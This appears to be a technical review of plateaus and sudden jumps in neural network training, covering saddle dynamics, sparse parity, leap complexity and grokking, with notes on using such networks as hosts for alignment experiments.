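| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 35 |

With a ratio of 0.5, the network has almost exactly rank 1 when it leaves the plateau, but with a ratio of 0.9, the second mode is already half grown and there is no clean rank-1 stage. Restoring that stage would require starting weights a trillion times smaller, and the plateau would last five times as long.

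#### Separation between units

Other networks have units whose output is quadratic in their incoming weights. One example is linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual normalising step, in which a head multiplies its key weights by its query weights. In these networks, the starting weights cause the movement from one saddle point to the next.

The equation dv/dt = v² shows the effect. Its solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is the starting value. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is still below 0.01. In a linear network, a 10 per cent lead at the start would stay at 10 per cent. Under quadratic growth, the unit that happens to start ahead learns its part of the task while the others stay near zero, and the process then repeats among those that remain.

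### What the theory predicts

The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested by simulating linear networks and linear self-attention on tasks with three modes. Adding hidden units to a linear network should have little effect, because the data determine how long the plateaus last. Adding attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting values in a bigger random sample lie closer together. The simulations matched both predictions.

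Making the singular values more nearly equal shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. When all three were equal, the linear network kept only its initial plateau and learned everything in one jump, while the attention model still learned in stages. An experimenter can therefore remove the separate stages in a linear network by changing the data, but in an attention model the stages also depend on the starting weights, so the jumps will vary more from one random seed to another.

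Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both, as expected, but with intermediate starting weights the networks still moved roughly from simple to complex solutions.

Zhang and colleagues predicted, and found, that when a linear network starts with large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance, its loss falls quickly at first and then goes through the usual plateaus and jumps. Such a network starts near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. This is the most useful prediction for alignment experiments because a network that has already learned a second behaviour from small weights should be in much the same condition, with a few directions large and the others still close to zero. This suggests that experimenters can train the second behaviour to full strength first and still get a delayed jump on the main task. The main task must require additional directions,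 though, because the loss fell rapidly with no plateau when the low-rank start had enough effective units for the whole task.

Under the theory, some networks should not behave this way. A network with large random weights in all directions is far from every useful invariant manifold, so nothing guides training past the saddles. Networks that need only one unit to express any solution, including linear networks with a single output, have no intermediate stages. A linear host therefore needs several outputs to show several jumps.

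Networks with tanh units are a subtler exception. Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so the weights line up along one direction as in a linear network. But once the weights grow, two tanh units with proportional weights no longer act as one unit, and training can leave the path to the next saddle. An early plateau in a tanh network is therefore poor evidence that more plateaus will follow.

### Predicting the next jump

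For two-layer networks, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the same picture into a procedure for computing when each jump comes and how far the loss falls. The procedure divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. Dormant neurons have almost no effect on the output, so during a plateau they don't influence one another. Each has a utility, which measures how well its output, with its weights scaled to unit length, matches the errors that the active neurons still make:

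utility = average over the data of (neuron's output) · (remaining error).

Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction of greatest utility and grows at a rate set by that utility. In a network of linear neurons, the logarithm of its size rises at a rate of twice the utility. The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. All active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining errors define new utilities, and the process repeats.

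The accumulated utility is a natural progress measure because it rises throughout the plateau, and the jump comes when it reaches a threshold set by the neuron's initial size. Unlike Gopalani and Hu's attention measure, it can be computed from just the training data and the current weights. It matches the earlier forecast in the aligned linear case, where a mode's maximum utility is s/2, so each layer's weights grow as e^(st) and the mode's strength grows as e^(2st).

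For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm in the limit of vanishing starting weights. Their conjecture for fully connected linear networks also covers correlated inputs, unlike the aligned solution, and it predicted the growth of the singular values well in simulations. For linear attention and networks with quadratic units, their formulas give only a lower bound on the time of the next jump, because Kunin and colleagues assume that dormant units turn to the best direction instantly. Running the procedure numerically gives a close match.

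One of their examples is modular addition, the usual task in work on grokking. They trained a quadratic network on the complete table of sums, so there were no held-out examples and no gap between memorising and generalising. The network still learned in steps, acquiring one frequency after another in order of how strongly each appeared in the encoding of the numbers. A researcher who wants to study this familiar mechanism could therefore get stepwise transitions without the long wait for generalisation.

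Kunin and colleagues have no general proof that the procedure matches gradient flow, and they name the restriction to two layers as its main limitation. They also note that loss curves in practice do not always have visible steps.

### Deep nonlinear networks

Results for deep networks with nonlinear units mostly concern the first escape. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study units that output max(x, 0), the common type called ReLU. They look at the fastest direction out of the saddle at the origin and prove that the weight matrices get closer to rank 1 in later layers. For layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

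8c / (√ℓ − c),

where c depends on the data and on the escape speed. This falls below 100 per cent, and so becomes informative, only beyond layer 81c². Unless c is well below 1, the bound has nothing to offer for a network of ordinary depth.

Experiments suggest that the effect appears much earlier. A six-layer network trained from small initial weights on handwritten digits passed two saddles. After the first, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. Plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so a ReLU host may need depth as well as small initial weights.

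In the fastest escape direction, the early layers can have rank higher than one. Bantzis and colleagues construct a task with eight points on a circle and alternating labels. The best rank-one direction has an escape speed of 0.41, while a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. Wider networks found the faster direction more often. The theorem describes the fastest direction but does not prove that training takes it, and finding it can be computationally intractable in the worst case. That later saddles follow in order of complexity is again a conjecture.

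*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves how long the first plateau lasts for smooth units such as tanh. The linear theory relies on exact balance between layers, which fails for nonlinear units. The balance changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the unit's response to an input z. For tanh this is roughly −(2/3)z³, which is negligible while the signals are small, so the layers stay nearly balanced for long enough that the balance controls the escape.

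In their set-up, the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at ordinary size. The escape time is then proportional to

- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more.

Γ is the length of the vector of correlations between the target and each input, which an experimenter can compute from the training data before the run. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the wait when two layers start small and multiplies it by about 100 when four layers do. A deep host can have the manageable timing of a two-matrix network if only two of its layers start small.

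For each r, Rawal and DeWeese set the constant using one starting scale, then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions were close in simulations with r from 1 to 6, and for targets built on real images of digits and objects. They also held when ordinary or stochastic gradient descent replaced gradient flow.

The theorem assumes squared error, a single output and inputs without extreme outliers. It also assumes that the network's initial output is positively correlated with the linear part of the target. Reversing the sign of the last weight matrix reverses this correlation, so an ordinary random start meets the condition at most half the time. With one output, all the features of a target enter through a single combined direction and leave the saddle together, so they do not produce separate jumps at this stage.

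The remaining condition is that Γ is not zero, which excludes sparse parity. In sparse parity, the answer is the product of two or more independent random signs, so its correlation with each sign alone is zero, and a network that starts near the origin has no linear signal to amplify.

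## Why gradient descent can learn sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a random string of n signs, and the right answer is the product of the signs at k hidden positions. The answer is −1 if an odd number of those k signs are −1, and +1 otherwise. Flipping any one of the k signs flips the answer, so a learner that ignores even one of them can do no better than guess.

A guess that gets only some of the hidden positions right is no more accurate than one that gets them all wrong. Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner predicts the product of the signs at 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying this prediction by the right answer gives x₃x₄, because x₁ and x₂ each appear twice and cancel. That product is +1 for half of all inputs, so the prediction is right half the time. Any two different parities are uncorrelated in this way. A (50, 3) task has 19,600 possible sets of hidden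 positions, and accuracy shows only whether a set is exactly right.

### Few examples, many queries

Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so around 15 examples are nearly enough to identify the correct set in a (50, 3) task. In general, the number needed grows only as k log n. The difficulty is the computation needed to find that set.

The statistical query model makes this precise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) describe it in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* as a restricted interface between a learner and its data. The learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all the data, to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples.

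*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition for why parities are hard in this model. A bounded function cannot correlate noticeably with many parities at once, because the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of the correlations can therefore exceed the tolerance τ. For every other parity, the reply can be the same as if the labels were coin flips. With a tolerance of 0.1, one query rules out at most 100 of the 19,600 sets, so a learner may need about 196 queries. Barak and colleagues explain that, in general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order n^k.

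This bound matters for neural networks because each entry of the gradient is an average over the data. A batch of B examples estimates that average with an error of about 1/√B, so gradient descent works much like a learner making statistical queries. However, the bound does not strictly apply to training on one example at a time, and specially constructed networks can avoid it if their gradients are precise enough.

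Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily avoids this obstacle. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, the answer is the sum of the hidden entries, modulo 2. Each example then gives one linear equation in n unknowns, and n independent equations identify the hidden positions. The method works because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging them.

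Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it has to add up many equations. Blum and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, a sum of 20 is correct only 50.6 per cent of the time. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns noisy sparse parities in time n^(o(k)), so the exponent in every known algorithm's running time grows at least in proportion to k. Gradient descent is slower than elimination on clean data but far more robust to wrong labels, because it uses averages, and the same noise only multiplies every correlation with the label by 0.8.

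### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues find a usable signal in a single neuron. It outputs max(w·x, 0), all its weights are 1, and the loss is −y times its output, where y is the right answer. The gradient for weight i is the average of

−y · xᵢ · (1 if the inputs add up to more than zero, otherwise 0).

Since y is a product of k signs, multiplying it by xᵢ cancels one of them if position i is relevant and adds another if it is not. For a relevant position, the gradient therefore measures how strongly a majority vote of the inputs correlates with a product of k − 1 signs. For an irrelevant position, the product has k + 1 signs. A majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer signs, so the relevant positions have larger gradients. The difference is the Fourier gap, named after the Fourier expansion, which expresses a function as a weighted sum of such products.

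Take n = 5 and k = 2, with hidden positions 1 and 2. For weight 1, y · x₁ is just x₂. If x₂ is +1, the inputs have a positive majority when at least two of the other four are +1, which happens in 11 cases out of 16. If x₂ is −1, at least three must be +1, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. The size of the gradient is half the difference:

½(11/16 − 5/16) = 0.1875.

For weight 3, y · x₃ is x₁x₂x₃. The table goes through the possibilities.

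| Number of +1s among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Probability | Product | Chance of a positive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | −1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/8 | +1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 1/8 − 9/32 + 3/32 = −0.0625. A gradient descent step with learning rate η therefore raises the two relevant weights by 0.1875η and lowers the other three by 0.0625η. The neuron's first gradient shows which positions matter, even though the neuron cannot compute the answer by itself. Barak and colleagues prove that if every entry is accurate to within half the gap, the k largest entries mark the hidden positions.

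The gap becomes very small in larger problems. The figures below come from their exact formula for the majority vote. The last column is one divided by the square of the gap, which is roughly the number of examples needed to detect it, ignoring a factor that grows with log n.

| n | k | Relevant gradient | Irrelevant gradient | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 64 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 330 |
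| 101 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 640 |
| 51 | 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 870,000 |
| 101 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 6.6 million |
| 51 | 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 240 million |

The relevant gradient is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the irrelevant one, so their ratio grows with n. But both gradients shrink, and the gap between them falls in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). The number of examples needed therefore grows as n^(k−1). Each example contributes to n gradient entries, so the total is about n^k queries, close to the lower bound.

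When n is odd, the calculation works only for even k. Flipping every input reverses a majority vote but leaves a product of an even number of signs unchanged, so the two cannot correlate. If k is odd, both k − 1 and k + 1 are even, so the gradient is zero at every position. A bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, breaks this symmetry if it is large enough to change the outcome of some votes.

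A neuron connected to fewer inputs can have a larger gap. If it draws on only s inputs, and these include the other k − 1 hidden positions, the relevant gradient is of order s^(−(k−1)/2), regardless of n. Few neurons will meet this condition by chance, so the network has to be wide. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) constructs a network of about (n/s)^(k−1) · log n such neurons that reveals all the hidden positions in one round of gradients, using an update rule designed for the purpose. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) shows in theory and in experiments that sparse starting weights and greater width both reduce the number of examples needed. An experimenter can therefore make the jump happen earlier without changing the task, although changing the width also changes the network's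 capacity for a second behaviour.

### A proof for two-layer networks

Barak and colleagues prove that a complete network with one hidden layer can use this signal to learn the task. The network has ReLU units and trains on the hinge loss, which penalises outputs that are wrong or too close to zero. The theorem has four main conditions:

- k is even, and n is odd and at least of order k⁴ times a logarithm.
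- The hidden layer's starting weights are all +1 or −1, chosen at random. Every unit has a twin with the opposite output weight, so the network's output starts at zero.
- The hidden layer has about k · 2^k units, times a logarithm. This number does not depend on n.
- Each batch contains about n^k examples, again times a logarithm.

With these starting weights, each hidden unit behaves like the all-ones neuron with some of its inputs flipped, so its gradients have the same sizes as before. The first step applies full weight decay, which erases the starting weights and leaves only the gradient. Some units now respond mainly to the sum of the k hidden signs. The correct label alternates between +1 and −1 as this sum increases, and k units with staggered biases can reproduce this pattern. After the first step, training changes only the output weights, which is a convex problem and therefore has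 no saddle points.

The hidden layer has to change for the network to learn sparse parity. Barak and colleagues show that a fixed set of features can fit every sparse parity only if there are very many features or the output weights are very large. The need for the hidden layer to change makes sparse parity a useful host, because the jump involves changes to weights that a second behaviour might share.

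The theorem does not fully explain sudden learning, though. The hidden positions emerge in the first step, so there is no plateau. The theorem also requires batches of about n^k examples, which is 6.8 million for n = 51 and k = 4, whereas real networks learn sparse parities from small batches, even of a single example. Real networks also learn from Gaussian or uniform starting weights. A proof for those weights would have to show that the gap exists for weighted votes as well as simple majorities, and mathematicians have few tools for showing that a Fourier coefficient is not too close to zero.

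Later proofs remove some of these restrictions. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the total number of examples to about n^(k−1), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The method updates each weight using only the sign of its gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold. It still needs starting weights of ±1 and batches of about n^(k−1) examples. Each unit also raises its input to the power k, so the designer has to know k in advance.

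*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies a setting closer to ordinary practice. It proves that standard stochastic gradient descent, training both layers of a ReLU network at once, can learn the parity from about n times a power of log n examples, but only for k = 2. In the first phase of training, the network is small and its neurons train almost independently, and a few of them learn the signal. In the second phase, those few grow until they dominate the output.

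### Where the plateau comes from

Barak and colleagues derive the plateau in an idealised network called the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the inputs into k equal blocks with one hidden position in each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. Knowing the blocks rules out some sets of positions, but (n/k)^k remain possible.

With the same loss as before, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all of them start at 1, they keep a common value w, and

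dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3 this is the same quadratic growth as in linear self-attention, and w = 1/(1 − t) has only doubled by t = 1/2 but goes to infinity at t = 1.

With 100 inputs, each block has one relevant weight, w, and 99 irrelevant weights that stay at 1. Together, the irrelevant inputs add a random amount to the block's sum, typically about 10 in size, and w reaches 10 only at t = 0.9. The error, calculated exactly for this case, stays above 49 per cent until w passes 3, at t = 0.67. It then falls to about 34 per cent at t = 0.9 and 1 per cent at t = 0.96.

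For gradient flow with k of at least 3, Barak and colleagues prove that the network spends almost all of its training time at an error of 49 per cent or worse. The rest of the time is at most of order m^(1−k/2), as a share of the total, where m is the number of inputs per block. This share is small only when m or k is large enough. It is a third in the example, but falls to about 3 per cent with 10,000 inputs per block, or to 4 per cent with k = 4 and only 100 inputs per block. An experimenter who wants an abrupt jump in a small network would therefore do better to raise k from 3 to 4 than to add inputs.

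The relevant weights grow by the same law as those of a deep linear network with k weight matrices whose output is still small, so the same kind of progress measure works. The measure here is 1/w^(k−2), which falls linearly with time and reaches zero at the blow-up time. Computing it requires the hidden positions, which the experimenter knows from having chosen them.

A separate theorem covers stochastic gradient descent on the same network with any batch size, including one. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, the network learns the task in about m^(2k−1) steps if the signs of its starting weights are favourable, which happens half the time.

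### Leap complexity

Other functions of a few hidden positions can be much easier to learn than parity. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) explains the difference with a quantity called the leap. Any function of a string of signs is a weighted sum of products of some of those signs. The function's leap is the largest number of new positions that any one product adds when the products are in the order that makes this number smallest.

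They conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network trained on one new example per step learns almost every function with leap L in about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps if L is 1.

| Function to learn | Leap | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | n |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ |

The first function is called a staircase. Its first term gives position 1 a large gradient from the start. Once the network responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives position 2 a large gradient, and each later term does the same for the next position. A parity consists of a single product, so the network has to find all k positions at once. With n = 50, the six-position parity in the last row would take on the order of 300 million steps, but adding the intermediate term x₁x₂x₃ would reduce this to on the order of 2,500.

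A function with several leaps should produce a plateau for each one, with longer plateaus for larger leaps. Abbe and colleagues saw this in a five-layer network learning x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, where the plateaus became more pronounced as n increased from 50 to 400. A host built on such a function could therefore have several jumps, and the experimenter could set the lengths of the plateaus by choosing the terms.

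The proofs cover less than the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove the upper bound for a two-layer network with bounded weights, trained one layer at a time on Gaussian inputs, when the target is one of certain sums of nested products. They prove that the plateaus are separate only when each leap is at least as large as the one before. For inputs that are strings of +1s and −1s, they prove that methods that learn from noisy correlations with the label need at least on the order of n^L queries.

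*The merged-staircase property* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, covers the leap-1 case for strings of signs. It proves that a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning in about n steps. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. Its three positions play identical roles, so training gives them equal weights and then takes much longer to distinguish them. Almost any other choice of coefficients avoids this problem.

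### How far the plateau is a saddle

The heuristic argument behind these results starts with a neuron whose weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, which gives each weight an initial size of about 1/√n. If the weights at the k hidden positions were all exactly zero, the average gradient would not make them grow. When they are close to zero, the average gradient on them is proportional to their (k − 1)th power, so for k of at least 3 they grow extremely slowly at first. In these k directions the plateau is a saddle, like those in deep linear networks, but a parity has only one leap and therefore only one such saddle. The rest of the network need not be near a resting point.

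In sparse parity, training starts near a saddle because the hidden positions hold only a small share of the weights, even if the weights are of ordinary size, whereas a linear network starts near one because all its weights are small. Increasing n brings the starting point in sparse parity closer to the saddle.

Sampling noise then determines the number of steps T. For the relevant weights to grow to full size, the learning rate times T must reach about n^(k/2−1), ignoring constant factors. The random part of the updates adds up to about the learning rate times √T, which must stay below the starting size of 1/√n. Both conditions can hold only if T is at least about n^(k−1), which matches the exponent from the Fourier gap.

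The output layer can use very little of the hidden layer's progress until near the end of training. For the Gaussian version of the task, Abbe and colleagues prove that if hidden-layer training stops too early, by a factor of a power of log n, no output weights let a narrow network fit the function to any useful degree. Retraining the output layer during the plateau would therefore reveal almost none of the progress, so an experimenter has to measure the weights at the hidden positions directly.

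Experimenters can also move the jump by changing the starting values of those weights, without changing the task or the data. In the product network with k = 3, starting the relevant weights at w₀ instead of 1 changes the blow-up time to 1/w₀, so doubling them halves the wait. In an ordinary network, experimenters would have to measure the size of the effect in trial runs.

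## Training runs on sparse parity

Ordinary training learns sparse parity without the restrictions the theorems need. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on tasks with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, using fresh examples at every step. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and either ReLU or kth-power activations. Eight had a single neuron with an unusual activation, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, which lets one neuron compute a parity. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums as the disjoint-PolyNet does, except that each sum uses all the inputs.

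They combined these networks with 11 batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. Across the nine tasks, this made 13,365 combinations. At the best of four learning rates, every combination reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 trials.

This is a lenient standard, and a researcher running an alignment experiment would want nearly every run to jump. Large batches made these 15 networks succeed much more reliably. Outside this group, two-layer networks with only k hidden units, the fewest that can represent the parity, and a one-layer transformer both needed batches of at least 16. The transformer also needed the Adam optimiser, because plain stochastic gradient descent solved only a few very small tasks.

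Success on tasks of this size is little evidence of how the networks find the answer. A (30, 4) task has 27,405 possible sets of hidden positions, so a program that tried one random set per step would also usually finish within 100,000 steps.

### Evidence against random search

The times at which networks succeed are more informative. A blind search has the same chance of success at every step, so about 6.7 per cent of searches, or some 67,000 in a million, would finish within the first tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, although some runs took far longer than the median. This result counts against blind search, and also against working through the possible sets in a fixed order, which would occasionally succeed early by luck.

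Starting weights affected when the jump happened much more than the data did. The loss curves of runs that began from the same weights but saw different random batches stayed close together, while runs from different starting weights jumped at very different times. An experimenter can therefore run a network once to find when it jumps, then restart it from the same weights with new data and schedule measurements around that time.

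Widening the network sped up learning only a little, although a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish about a thousand times sooner if each neuron were searching independently. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million units on tasks with k = 3 and n = 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. The time to success levelled off at large widths. The main benefit of width was that very slow runs became rarer, so a wide network is the better choice when every run has to make the transition on schedule.

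The growth of training time with n and k gives mixed evidence on whether the networks search at random. Nothing in the starting weights favours functions of only a few inputs, and a search that did not know k would have to check about a billion subsets of 30 positions. But the networks finished in a time that grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k. In a finer set of runs, with k up to 8, this power law held for small n, but training time grew faster at larger n. Barak and colleagues also count this faster growth against random search, because an exhaustive search would keep the same exponent. It seems weaker evidence than the absence of early successes, since many other methods could also do worse on larger problems.

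They suggest that the slowdown happens because the weights drift. The signal is clearest in the gradient at the starting weights, but training moves the weights while it is still averaging out the noise. They have not tested this directly. An experimenter should not use jump times at n = 20 to predict the jump at n = 200.

### Measuring progress during the plateau

The most direct measurement is the size of the weights at the hidden positions. In Barak and colleagues' plots, these weights grow steadily during the plateau, and the loss begins to fall only once they are larger than all the other weights.

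A second measure does not require the hidden positions. It is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training,

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

Sampling noise moves each weight in proportion to √t, while the larger gradients at the hidden positions move the weights there in proportion to t and eventually dominate. To check this, Barak and colleagues compared networks learning a parity with networks trained on noise. The curves clearly differed even while both losses were flat. The paper shows this in example runs and does not report how early the difference appears or how accurately ρ predicts the jump.

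A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends heavily on k. For the all-ones neuron with n = 51, the gradient at a hidden position is 0.056 when k = 2 and 0.0011 when k = 4. With batches of 32, the sampling noise in each gradient entry is about 0.125. If the weights stayed near their starting values, a weight's consistent movement would exceed the noise after about 5 steps for k = 2 and about 13,000 for k = 4. The measure would not be useful before then. It would also include any movement caused by training a second behaviour, so the weights at the hidden positions are the safer measure in a host.

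The third measure is the Fourier gap, recalculated during training. Barak and colleagues computed the average gradient over all 2ⁿ possible inputs, then subtracted the largest entry at an irrelevant position from the largest entry at a hidden one. In ten runs with a single sine-wave neuron, the gap was positive from the start, though somewhat smaller than for a majority vote, and it grew during training. The theory does not explain this growth. Drifting weights strengthened the signal in this small problem, though they may slow learning in large ones. The exact calculation is practical only for small n because the number of inputs rises from 32,768 at n = 15 to about 10¹⁵ at n = 50.

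### Networks without a plateau

When the hidden units raised their input to the kth power and both the width and the batch size were large, networks learned sparse parity without a plateau, and the error fell steadily from the start. ReLU networks had a plateau at every batch size. Barak and colleagues leave the reason open.

An experimenter could use this exception by training the same wide power-unit network twice, once with small batches and once with large ones, and comparing a second behaviour between the run that learns the new capability suddenly and the run that learns it gradually. This would help separate the effect of suddenness from the effect of learning the task at all, though imperfectly, because small batches also add noise to every weight.

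A single parity has only one leap, but in some ReLU networks the error falls in several steps because different neurons learn the hidden positions at different times. The number of steps in a loss curve is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of stages in the task.

A further experiment by Barak and colleagues, on networks whose units square their input, shows that the jump can depend on several layers at once. One such layer can represent a product of only two signs, and if it trains alone on a parity of three or more, its average gradient is zero. But a network with two such layers learned parities of up to four positions within 20,000 steps in all ten runs. The later layer changes the gradient that reaches the first, so the first layer can learn something useful only in combination. Freezing the later layer in such a network would probably prevent the jump.

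### Adjusting the time of the jump

Increasing n or k lengthens the plateau but also changes the task, so it is useful for designing a host but not for creating a control run. Batch size has a less regular effect. For their detailed timing runs, Barak and colleagues chose batches of 32 because smaller batches made the timing more variable and larger ones slowed convergence.

Label noise delays the jump without changing the hidden rule. If a share p of the labels is wrong, every correlation with the label is multiplied by 1 − 2p, while the sampling noise stays about the same. The number of examples needed to detect the signal therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2p)².

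| Labels flipped | Remaining signal | Examples needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

Barak and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on a (50, 3) task with up to 49 per cent of the labels flipped. It still found the hidden positions, though much more slowly when the noise was high and the batches were small. At a constant learning rate, the noisy runs did not always settle at perfect accuracy. The network's ability to learn from noisy labels also rules out the unlikely possibility that networks learn clean parities by implicitly performing Gaussian elimination, which fails under such noise.

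A network trained on completely random labels is a good control. It never learns suddenly, but its updates during the plateau should closely resemble those of a network that is about to do so.

### Small training sets and grokking

All the results so far use fresh examples, so the networks have no fixed set to memorise. When Barak and colleagues reused a limited training set, the outcome depended on its size. With a large set, performance on new examples improved along with performance on the training set. With a very small one, the network never learned the rule. With a set of intermediate size, the network grokked, meaning that it fitted the training examples early but its performance on new ones jumped much later. Stronger weight decay allowed networks to generalise from smaller sets, but too much prevented them from learning at all.

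Edelman and colleagues mapped this territory with about 200,000 training runs. They turn the statistical query bound into a trade between four resources. For gradient descent to succeed on every parity with a probability above δ, it must satisfy

(number of weights) × (number of steps) × (1/τ²) × (1/δ) > ½ × (number of possible sets),

where τ is now the error in the gradient, so 1/τ² stands for the number of examples. The last factor represents luck, because a method that only has to succeed occasionally can get by with less of everything else. The bound is useful for understanding the trade but far too weak to predict a jump. For a (50, 3) task the right-hand side is 9,800, and a network with 100 hidden units has about 5,200 weights, so it meets the condition in two steps.

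The actual trade-off has to be measured by experiment. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on tasks with n from 50 to 300 and k = 3 or 4. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the training set from 100 to a million examples, with 50 runs for each combination of settings. They counted a run as successful if its error on new examples fell to 10 per cent or less within 100,000 steps.

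Wide networks often succeeded with little data. On a (100, 4) task, which has 3.9 million possible sets of four inputs, networks of some widths succeeded in 96 to 98 per cent of runs with only 2,000 examples. At some training set sizes, increasing the width alone raised the success rate from zero to 100 per cent. Wider networks also needed fewer steps, and extra width never reduced the success rate by more than sampling error.

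This result is compatible with Barak and colleagues' finding that width hardly helps, because the two concern different conditions. Training on fresh data eventually provides enough examples for any neuron to learn the hidden positions. A fixed training set limits the accuracy of the gradient, so success depends on the few neurons that start with a large Fourier gap, and a wider network has more of them. An experimenter who trains on fresh data can therefore widen a host to make room for a second behaviour without much changing when the jump happens. With a small fixed set, widening the host would also affect the jump's timing and the chance that it happens at all.

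In another experiment, Edelman and colleagues tested whether the lucky neurons owed their success to their starting weights. They trained a network of 100 units on a (50, 5) task, kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights, and reset them to their starting values. When retrained on new random data, these five neurons learned quickly, while most groups of five with new random starting weights did not. In this set-up, where each neuron started with only two non-zero weights, the starting values largely decided which neurons would compute the parity. An experimenter could find those neurons in a trial run and then train a second behaviour into the same neurons or into different ones.

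Starting each neuron with two non-zero weights also let networks solve larger problems that they failed on with the standard starting weights. Edelman and colleagues found that two worked best but do not fully understand why. They also do not explain why, in some settings, networks succeeded with a moderate number of examples, failed with more, and succeeded again with more still. This effect disappeared in wider networks, and the training set sizes at which it occurred depended on weight decay. Anyone using a fixed training set should test the exact size they plan to use.

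*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) uses sparse parity as a grokking task, with 40 inputs, k = 3, 1,000 training examples and 1,000 hidden units. Leon added seven mechanisms modelled loosely on the brain and tested them in different combinations, with 20 runs of each. Two of them accounted for most of the effect. One repeatedly cuts the first layer down to the 35 per cent of connections with the largest weights. The other, homeostasis, makes a neuron harder to activate if it responds too often and easier if it responds too rarely.

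| Mechanisms in use | Perfect on training set (epoch) | Perfect on test set (epoch) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 137 |
| Connection cutting and homeostasis | 19 | 22 |
| All seven | 16 | 18 |

An epoch is one pass through the training set, or about 32 steps here. Connection cutting alone brought perfect test accuracy forward to epoch 43, and homeostasis alone to epoch 69. The test set held only 100 examples, so perfect accuracy is a coarse measure, but the differences are large enough to show that the task can be learned without such a long delay. Neither mechanism is an ideal control for an alignment experiment, because cutting 65 per cent of the connections could directly remove a second behaviour, and homeostasis changes how every neuron responds.

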